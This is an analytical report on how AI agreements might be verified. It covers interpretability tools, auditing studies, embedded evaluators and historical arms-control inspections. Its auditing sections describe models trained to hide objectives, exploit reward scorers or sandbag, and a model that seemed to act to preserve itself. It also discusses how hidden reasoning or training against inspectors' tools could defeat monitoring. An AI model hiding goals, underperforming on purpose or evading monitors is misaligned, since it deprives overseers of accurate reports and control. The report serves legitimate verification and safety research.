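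Newer methods turn internal activity into text that people can read. For its natural language autoencoders, Anthropic trained its model Claude to do this with its own activity. One model writes a description of *h*, another tries to rebuild *h* from the description alone, and training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction. An inspector can read the descriptions without specialised training, but a good reconstruction does not guarantee that every statement in a description is true. The model that writes the descriptions is also a large model that someone has to train. If the inspected party trained it, the inspector faces much the same problem as with a false reference design for a chip.

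A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, produces single words instead of sentences. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Researchers average these tables over many pieces of text to get a fixed formula for each layer, which converts *h* into words for the concepts it represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by grouping similar activity, calculating a separate table for each group and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor results. In their tests, the new version better revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though they present the work as preliminary. They published the code and a demonstration on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so outsiders can try it.

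### Tests with a planted secret

Nobody knows what is hidden in a real model, so it is hard to tell how often these methods miss something. Researchers therefore test them by planting a secret in a model and asking others to find it, much as Puschner and colleagues did with altered chip layouts.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring system that rewards models during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes that did not call for it, because it had learned that the system gave such recipes higher scores. It did not reveal this objective when people asked about it. Four teams had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training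 data and ordinary questions. The fourth team could only ask the model questions and did not find it.

This is a good argument for deep access, but it is hard to know which part of the access mattered. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, which included documents describing the scorer's flaws. A state hiding a violation would be unlikely to leave such documents in the records it showed inspectors.

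*AuditBench* (2026), a later and much larger test, used 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a particular country, that the models do not admit to when asked. An AI agent investigated the models, and the researchers varied its tools to see how much each one helped. The agent had most success with tools that only question the model, especially those that generate many varied prompts. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but less. In some cases a tool produced evidence for the right answer, but the agent failed to use it.

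On this evidence, inspectors might be able to learn a good deal about a model without examining its internals. But the result may depend as much on the agent as on the tools, and *AuditBench* dates from February 2026, so newer agents may use interpretability tools better. *AuditBench* also planted behaviours that the right question can reveal, and questioning would probably work less well against a behaviour that appears only after a secret password.

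*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) is the closest test to what inspectors would need for the safety tests in the example rule. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform. Another team could not reliably identify which ones, either by questioning the models or by examining their internal activity. A little extra training, in some cases on a single correct example, restored the underperforming models to full ability. But the same training improved some of the normal models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been trained to underperform.

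This may matter less for an AI agreement. If the rule is that a released model must not be able to design a dangerous virus, inspectors need to know the most the model can do. Extra training helps to show this, whether or not anyone tried to hide the ability. Inspectors would need either the weights or a developer willing to run the training for them.

### How reliable are the methods now?

Developers already use interpretability in their safety work, although they expect less of it than they once did. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of its models. Over the past year it has moved towards research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). A complete account of how a model works has proved difficult to produce. Translating internal activity into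 text has gone better, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that do this, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team also gave up ambitious reverse engineering to work on more practical problems.

Examining a model from the inside can help explain incidents. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours about a model that seemed to be acting to preserve itself. His team investigated and found that the model was just very confused. An inspector who reported only the behaviour might have caused needless alarm.

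Inspectors will probably need internal methods more over time. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this trend continues, question-only tools may lose the advantage they had in *AuditBench*.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board noted in 2025 that even developers find many properties of their own models difficult to verify. It judged interpretability inadequate for international verification, and that still seems right despite the progress since then. A developer can benefit greatly from an unreliable tool, because a false alarm takes up only some staff time and the developer can run more tests. An inspector who acts on a false alarm may wrongly accuse a state, and the absence of an alarm proves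 little. The inspected party may also know which tools the inspectors use and train its model until those tools find nothing.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board was more hopeful about checking whether a developer has followed an agreed safety-testing procedure, which it thought possible immediately or in the near future. Such checks would be enough for the part of the example rule that requires tests before release, provided the tests are sound.

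### Who can do it?

Equipment is much less of an obstacle to examining models than to examining chips, and many states could afford it. A weight usually takes up two bytes, so the 27-billion-weight Qwen model in the Jacobian lens demonstration needs 54 gigabytes of memory, which fits on one high-end AI chip. A model with a trillion weights needs about two terabytes, or between ten and thirty such chips, depending on their memory. Training sparse autoencoders and translators takes more computing power, but still far less than training the model did.

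Skilled people are harder to find, and the developers employ many of them. The developers also have the weights, the training data, the records and the staff who made the decisions, so they can examine their own models at every level. Outsiders get whatever access they can negotiate. Anthropic works with METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit laboratory Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. None of these organisations is Chinese. A few government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, also test closed models, sometimes jointly with institutes from other countries.

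Nobody needs the developer's permission to examine an open-weight model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its 2025 assessments of Qwen and of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek as having no company involvement, while those of GPT-5 and Claude were partnerships. The US government has also evaluated DeepSeek's models. A state with no access to closed models can train its inspectors on open ones, but it will not know how well their skills carry over to a closed model with a different design.

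### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators had little control over what they could publish. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten working days of access over the internet. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

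In September 2026, both companies promised to let evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's. In October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had started. Its six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

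OpenAI's version is more restrictive. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears to offer much less, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with two of the OpenAI agreements. The Apollo Research column draws on Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the terms Mowshowitz quotes.

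| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, announced October 2026 | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Six people for four months |
| Scope | Employee-like access, including internal tools | A handful of models, selected internal evaluations, past transcripts, safety documents | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring records |
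| Publication | METR publishes its results; Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls the text but can publish nothing about internal-only models | Two public reports |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication, and it receives Transluce's report before release. It approves which Transluce staff take part and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. In return, Transluce can report publicly what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the company's management will see the unredacted evidence. In an AI agreement, a committee of the member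 states could have a similar role, if the inspected party were willing to trust the committee with its secrets.

The restriction on internal-only models is serious. Transluce will have access to at least one, but the public will learn nothing about it. That would be acceptable under the example rule for safety tests, which applies only to released models, but not for the limit on training, which a developer could break with a model it never releases. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it in interviews only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but readers may not learn what the employee said.

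METR has a narrower assignment at OpenAI. It will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards successful behaviour, and it can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will analyse the internal activity of OpenAI's models, so its work is the closest of the four to deep inspection. It will publish some findings as the work goes on, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

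No standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and there is no settled way to fund them, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). METR and Transluce accept no payment from the companies for this work, though the companies cover costs such as computing. Anthropic is paying Accenture but says pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

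### A finding that readers cannot check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that an outside team can learn a lot from a company's records and staff, though little of it may reach the public. To find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR's staff worked for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

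METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The estimate is based partly on a combined benchmark score, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, or 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

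Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and describe the missing material in general terms. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

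There is no sign that Anthropic tried to suppress an unwelcome conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published at the same time, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and it criticised the report for understating the acceleration. A company with a veto over the review might well have blocked these criticisms.

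Even so, a reader who doubts the estimate cannot test it. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Another expert might therefore have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence, but a second team would need the same access to find out.

An AI agreement would soon face this problem. Anthropic says it cannot publicly share some commercially sensitive information, such as information about computing power and training. Inspectors would need this information to check compliance with a limit on training. They might be allowed to see it, but the other parties to the agreement would receive a conclusion without the most important numbers.

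### Chips can leave the building

TechInsights could take Huawei's chips apart because chips are physical goods that people buy and resell. Other laboratories can buy the same type of chip and check its findings. A closed model's weights stay on the developer's machines, where the developer can watch what inspectors do and end their access.

Inspectors could use a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, to check that the developer has not substituted another model. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so if the tested model and the model in use have the same fingerprint, they are identical. The fingerprint does not reveal the weights. However, if the machine that calculates it belongs to the inspected party, the inspector has to trust that machine.

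If owners allowed it, models would be easier than chips for several laboratories to examine, because each laboratory could run the same test on its own copy of the weights and compare results, whereas only one can tear down a given chip. Laboratories can already do this with the models that DeepSeek and Alibaba publish. For a closed model, every additional laboratory needs the owner's permission, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be careful about what it publishes. Bot Mutiny notes that METR raised this concern about its own work, writing that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

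## Why might a finding from a single inspector be doubted?

A state that cannot repeat an inspection has to decide how much to trust the inspector. Even a skilled inspector can lie, keep quiet, work for an intelligence service, use a method that doesn't work or refuse to show its evidence. Different parties worry about different failures.

### Five failures

A false accusation would harm the inspected party most, but it would also harm states that joined in sanctions. An inspector might invent a violation, or present a doubtful result as certain, to justify sanctions or slow down a competitor. This is easier to get away with when few states or firms can inspect, because the accused may be the only other party able to show that the accusation is wrong, and few will trust its denial.

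An inspector can also stay silent about a friend's violation. This worries the friend's rivals and any state that has given something up on the understanding that everyone else has too. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. They write that states have historically not used their right to demand a special "challenge" inspection when a great power backed the violator. For AI, they propose that unusual patterns of computing trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. Private laboratories also have reason to stay silent, because they can lose access to a country over an unwelcome finding, as TechInsights did in China.

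Spying is a separate problem, because an inspector may report accurately and still use the visit to collect secrets. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections offered assurance but also opportunities for espionage, and the treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that most needed inspectors. In an AI agreement, a monitor checking the size of a training run could learn how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Daley adds that the inspected party has to consider what future AI systems might infer from stored data.

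Honest inspectors can all make the same mistake, which should worry every party, including the inspectors. Laboratories that rely on similar images of a chip's back would all miss the lookalike cells that Dorschel and colleagues found, and would agree that the chip was clean. Chemical weapons inspectors rely on agreement between laboratories, but it means little if the laboratories share a flawed method.

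An inspector may also have good evidence that it cannot show without revealing an intelligence source, a trade secret or a method of detection. Governments must then take the finding on trust or ignore it, and the accused cannot answer evidence it has not seen. Redactions caused a milder version of this problem for readers of METR's report on Anthropic.

### How far should a report change a state's mind?

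An example with illustrative numbers gives an idea of how much bias matters. Suppose a state thinks there is a 20% chance that another state has broken the agreement. A laboratory detects 90% of violations and wrongly reports a violation in 5% of compliant cases. Out of 10,000 cases like this one, 2,000 would be violations and 8,000 would not.

An honest laboratory would correctly report 1,800 of the violations and wrongly report 400 of the compliant cases as violations. A report should therefore raise the state's estimate of the probability of a violation from 20% to 1,800/2,200, or 82%.

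Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the inspector would accuse the other state whatever the laboratory found. It would then make such accusations in 600 of the violations and 2,400 of the compliant cases. In the remaining 1,400 violations and 5,600 compliant cases it would report honestly, which adds 1,260 correct accusations and 280 false ones. The totals are 1,860 correct and 2,680 false, so an accusation should produce only a 41% belief that a violation occurred.

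In general, let p be the state's starting belief, d the detection rate, f the rate of false alarms and b the chance that the inspector would accuse regardless. After an accusation, the belief should be

p(b + (1 − b)d) / [p(b + (1 − b)d) + (1 − p)(b + (1 − b)f)].

If a second laboratory is unbiased and makes its errors independently, it will confirm 90% of the 1,860 correct accusations but only 5% of the 2,680 false ones. That leaves 1,674 correct accusations and 134 false ones, so the probability that an accusation is correct rises to 93%.

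A second laboratory helps much less if it shares the first one's bias, perhaps because the same government controls both. Both then accuse regardless of what they find in the same 600 violations and 2,400 compliant cases. In the rest, they both accuse only if both honestly find a violation, which happens in 81% of the 1,400 violations and 0.25% of the 5,600 compliant cases. That makes 1,734 correct joint accusations and 2,414 false ones, so the probability of a violation when both accuse is 42%, barely higher than with one laboratory.

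| Who reports a violation | Correct reports | False reports | Belief in a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One honest laboratory | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| One laboratory that may be biased | 1,860 | 2,680 | 41% |
| The same laboratory and an unbiased, independent one | 1,674 | 134 | 93% |
| Two laboratories with a shared bias | 1,734 | 2,414 | 42% |
| Ten laboratories with a shared bias | 1,088 | 2,400 | 31% |
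| Three laboratories with separate biases | 1,609 | 301 | 84% |

The independence of laboratories matters more than their number. Ten laboratories with a shared bias are less convincing than one. If ten honest laboratories each independently miss one violation in ten, all ten will detect the same violation only about 35% of the time, so a unanimous verdict starts to suggest coordination. Three laboratories with unrelated biases are slightly more convincing than a single honest one, even though each of the three might report a violation whether or not one occurred.

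A shared method has a similar effect to a shared bias. Two honest laboratories would raise belief to 99% if they made their mistakes independently. If the same cases mislead both, belief stays at the 82% reached with the first laboratory alone.

A report that all is well is also less reliable if the inspector might hide a violation. After such a report from an honest inspector, the chance of a violation is 2.6%. If there is a 30% chance that the inspector would cover up whatever it found, the chance of a violation rises to 8.7%.

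States will also start from different beliefs. Suppose an ally of the accused thinks a violation is only 5% likely and a rival thinks it is 60% likely. After hearing the same accusation from the possibly biased inspector, the ally should reach 13% and the rival 81%, so they could reasonably disagree about sanctions. Independent confirmation would raise these estimates to 72% and 99%. The two states would probably also disagree about the 30%, because nobody can measure an inspector's bias directly and each government will judge it partly by its own politics.

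### The camera relays in Iraq

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), created in 1991 to find and eliminate Iraq's banned weapons, depended on governments for experts and equipment. From 1993 it used cameras to monitor weapons sites and research facilities, eventually more than 300 of them. Inspectors drove out to collect the tapes until March 1996, when UNSCOM, with Iraq's consent, began sending the images to Baghdad by radio through relay stations.

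Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post article *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* that the American technicians who installed and maintained this system were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas in the relay stations to intercept the Iraqi military's microwave communications. Most of what they collected had nothing to do with banned weapons. One UNSCOM inspector said the commission had no interest in the "troop rotation policy" of an Iraqi army corps.

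UNSCOM's leaders knew about a separate American operation that listened for Iraqi efforts to hide weapons. Washington did not tell them about the antennas because, as one official told Gellman, it did not want to rely on a multinational body. Officials had considered that discovery might discredit international arms control, but they thought it unlikely. An Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed encrypted transmissions and guessed that Americans were spying from the UN's headquarters. British intelligence intercepted the agent's message and asked the Americans for an explanation in May 1997.

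Gellman's account draws on government documents and unnamed officials, and not everyone believed it. Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's first head, pointed out that Iraqi counterintelligence was constantly dismantling the relay stations and should have found the antennas. The White House insisted that everything the United States did was in support of UNSCOM, but would not comment on whether it had kept the commission uninformed, according to CBS News. The administration did confirm the other operation. It said it had given UNSCOM the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. Newspapers had reported that information from this operation helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes on Iraq.

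UNSCOM may still have been right about Iraq's weapons despite the spying. Springer reports in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that in March 1999 a UN panel generally supported UNSCOM's work and recommended monitoring that would be, "if anything, more intrusive". However, 14 of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), so the panel was not an independent check.

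The newspaper reports did more damage to the prospect of future inspections. Iraq had already banned inspections in August 1998, before the reports appeared, but the reports supported its long-standing complaints of espionage and strengthened Russia's case for abolishing UNSCOM. Springer notes that the UN panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments.

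That would have solved only part of the problem. UNSCOM had spies despite its mix of nationalities, and Vest and Madsen (1999) claim that France and Russia also used inspectors for spying. Moreover, the antennas were in the equipment. An AI inspectorate that borrowed its cameras, power meters or network taps from one capable state would take a similar risk, unless someone other than the supplier could open the devices and understand what they did.

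### The Niger documents

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States and Britain alleged that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. Some of the evidence came from documents that a foreign government had given the United States. According to the CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), the IAEA asked for information about Iraqi attempts to buy uranium, and in February the United States gave it the documents but expressed concern about whether they were genuine.

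The IAEA needed no rare equipment to check the documents. It compared their format, contents and signatures with correspondence from Niger's government, VOA reported. On 7 March the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they were "not authentic" and that these specific allegations were unfounded, according to Dawn's *ElBaradei debunks proof against Iraq as fake*.

Other experts with the same papers could have repeated the comparison. The best reason to believe the result, though, is that the CIA accepted it, even though the US government would have gained from a good argument against it. The CIA's internal note of 11 March, which it released in 2019, does not dispute the IAEA's conclusion. Similarly, in the worked example, an inspector inclined to protect a state is as believable as an honest one when it accuses that state, because it would only do so after an honest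 examination.

While only a few governments had the documents, everyone else had to take those governments' word for what the documents showed. The IAEA's independence became useful once it had the evidence. This matters beyond Iraq because the IAEA also relies on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret nuclear sites, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains.

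An AI inspectorate would probably receive similar tips, such as a leaked log of a forbidden training run. To test the log, the inspectorate would want to compare it with genuine records from the same developer. A falsely accused developer would have good reason to supply them, but a guilty one could refuse or forge them.

The IAEA's finding was narrow. Forged documents do not prove that Iraq never looked for uranium, and ElBaradei said the agency would examine new evidence. The finding was believable, but the United States and Britain still invaded Iraq less than two weeks later.

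### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the American chip company Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in its H20 AI chip and provide "proof materials". The Trump administration had let Nvidia resume sales of the chip to China about two weeks earlier, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) noted that some American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions. That gave China a reason to be suspicious, but the proposal was for future chips and is not evidence about the H20.

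Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In August it published a longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Nvidia argued that a secret way into a chip would help hackers, and cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. The post contains no test results. The Communist Party newspaper People's Daily demanded "convincing security evidence", according to All About Industries' *Why business with China is becoming more challenging* (2025).

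Nvidia's denial is very weak evidence that its chips have no backdoor, because a company that had built one would deny it just as firmly. China's suspicion is not much better evidence, because the government also wants to build up its own chip industry. In the following weeks, authorities discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In September the regulator told companies to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Either fear of backdoors or a desire for companies to buy Chinese chips could explain these actions.

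Proving that the H20 has a backdoor would be easier than proving that it has none. A Chinese laboratory that found one could publish its location and the signal that activates it, and anyone with an H20 could then check the claim without trusting the laboratory. No such public demonstration seems to have followed. This is only weak evidence that the chip has no backdoor, since a state that discovered one might prefer to keep it secret and study it.

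Nvidia has no equally convincing way to prove its innocence. Handing over the H20's design files would not settle the matter and would give valuable secrets to a country trying to replace Nvidia's products.

### Tests that others can rerun

On 30 September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small government institute, published an evaluation of three open-weight DeepSeek models and four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of the benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

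Readers had good reasons to suspect CAISI of bias. It is part of the Commerce Department, and its tasks include assessing "adversary" AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, objects that the evaluation contains no evidence of backdoors or spying code in the weights. That is a fair answer to some of the panic online, but CAISI's published key findings do not mention backdoors. Anyone who doubts CAISI's motives can still check its results by downloading the same model, trying the trick and counting the responses.

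This works less well when the benchmarks are private. In April 2026 CAISI tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and concluded that it was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek had reported that it matched American models about two months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. To rule out a faulty set-up, it also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one public test, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). The table gives some of the scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

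| Benchmark | Availability | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 81% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | CAISI's selection from an existing platform | 71% | 32%, estimated from a subset |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | Limited | 79% | 46% |
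| PortBench (software) | CAISI's own, not public | 78% | 44% |

The gaps are small on the public tests and large on the three that outsiders would find hardest to rerun. This does not mean that CAISI cheated. Developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so hidden questions are often a better measure of ability. But hiding them also makes the result harder to check. An inspectorate could reduce this problem by publishing the questions afterwards or letting an institute from another country run them.

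A second institute adds little confidence in a finding if it joins the same evaluation as the first. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Because the two institutes shared a method, a mistake in it would have misled both.

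CAISI has become harder to judge from outside. Now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, it has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to suit the AI industry, though others think the move could bring the institute more influence and money. In October the administration was also planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information.

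This makes little difference for DeepSeek's models, since others can test them. But CAISI has also tested closed American models with some of their safeguards switched off, which few outsiders can do. If it found something alarming and didn't disclose it, other countries would have little chance of finding out.

### When two rivals inspect each other

The strongest case against needing many inspectors is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which had no neutral inspectorate and didn't require that a third party be able to repeat the inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and checked that no truck left with a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Baker finds no known major failure in the verification systems of the INF Treaty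 or the later START and New START treaties between the same rivals.

The inspections mostly involved simple measurements, so neither side had to rely on the other's laboratories. Both also had satellites to back up what their inspectors saw. Each had people in the other's country, so either could have retaliated in kind if the other had abused its access. An inspector who found a violation had to convince only one government, which could then decide for itself whether to protest or leave the treaty.

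Mutual inspection can reassure outsiders, because a rival has little reason to cover up a violation. In the worked example, the inspector with a 30% chance of accusing its rival whatever it finds reports compliance only when it is being honest. After such a report, the chance of a violation is 2.6%, the same as with an honest laboratory. An accusation from this inspector raises the chance to only 41%. Outsiders can therefore rely on the two rivals when both report compliance, but not when one accuses the other.

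In 2014, after inspections under the INF Treaty had ended, the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the treaty banned, and Russia denied it. The American case rested largely on secret intelligence, and NATO did not formally declare Russia in violation until December 2018. The United States left the treaty the following year.

Mutual inspection could also work in an AI agreement between the United States and China if they were similarly good at it. If only one of them could find a well-hidden Trojan, the other would have to rely on its rival's word, which is much worse than relying on a neutral laboratory.

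A larger agreement could not rely on states inspecting one another. If twenty states did so, each would have to send inspectors to nineteen others, for a total of 380 separate arrangements, and most would have no laboratory capable of deep inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that, in the treaties they studied, bilateral agreements used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while multilateral ones used an institution's inspectors 47% of the time. They argue that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as politically motivated.

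The two rivals might also not always want to catch each other. If both found it convenient to exceed the training limit, each could overlook the other's violation, and the other states might have no means of noticing.

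## How does the IAEA keep its nuclear findings from depending on one laboratory?

For decades, the International Atomic Energy Agency has given its members findings that most of them cannot reproduce. Under its safeguards system, inspectors check that states are not using civilian nuclear material to make weapons. In June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, but only 13 had laboratories in the network that analyses the inspectors' samples, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

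Nuclear material samples, one of the two kinds inspectors take, contain uranium or plutonium that a state has declared. The IAEA's own laboratory in Seibersdorf, near Vienna, analyses nearly all of them (Balsley, Humphrey and Baude, 2024, *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand*). This comes close to depending on one laboratory, but the IAEA can compare the laboratory's results with what the state has already reported about the material.

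The dust in environmental samples can reveal activities that a state has not declared. There may be no other figure to compare with the result, so it matters more who does the analysis. The IAEA sends these samples to at least two laboratories, and laboratories in its member states do most of the work.

### From a cloth to a conclusion

Inspectors sample dust by wiping a surface with a cotton cloth ten centimetres square, which picks up millions of particles. A stray particle from another plant could lead to a false accusation, so inspectors first swipe their own clothing to record any particles they brought with them. They work in pairs, one handling the used cloths and the other the clean equipment, as Wagman explains in *Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin*. Each cloth goes into its own plastic bag, which is carried by hand or sent by secure transport to the IAEA.

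When the samples arrive, laboratory staff give each one a new label that hides its origin. They screen the samples for radioactive substances and pass the results to IAEA analysts, who choose the laboratories for detailed analysis and tell them what to measure.

The new label makes selective cheating harder because a laboratory that wanted to incriminate a rival or protect an ally would first have to guess which state the dust came from. The protection is probably incomplete, since an unusual mix of particles might identify the state, especially if the IAEA has already published findings about it. States also have to trust the IAEA's staff not to reveal which label belongs to which state.

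Laboratories use two main types of analysis. In bulk analysis, the laboratory dissolves the whole cloth and measures the amount and average composition of the uranium and plutonium it held, which takes three to four weeks. In particle analysis, the laboratory vacuums particles off the cloth and measures them individually with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts atoms by weight. This usually takes a few days. The IAEA typically sends samples out for both at the same time, so two laboratories may support each other's results even though they make different measurements.

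Two laboratories doing particle analysis do not measure the same particles, so a swipe is only roughly a split sample, meaning one divided among laboratories to compare their results. If one uranium particle in a thousand is highly enriched and each laboratory measures 500 particles, each has a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of finding at least one that is highly enriched. The chance that exactly one of the two laboratories finds any is 48%, so they will often disagree even if neither has made a mistake. The second laboratory is still useful because it raises the chance of finding at least one highly enriched particle from 39% to 63%.

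The laboratories send their results to a secure database. IAEA experts compare the results with the state's declarations and other evidence, such as satellite images and inspection reports. Although several laboratories may contribute results, the IAEA alone judges whether the state has broken its agreement.

### Why a single particle can be enough

Uranium atoms come in several weights, called isotopes. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235, while weapons typically use about 90%. The IAEA classes uranium with 20% or more uranium-235 as highly enriched.

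Ordinary chemical processing hardly changes these proportions, because isotopes of the same element behave almost identically. Raising the share of uranium-235 takes special equipment, usually centrifuges that spin uranium gas at high speed. A particle with 50% uranium-235 therefore shows that somebody has enriched uranium, but it doesn't show who did it or where.

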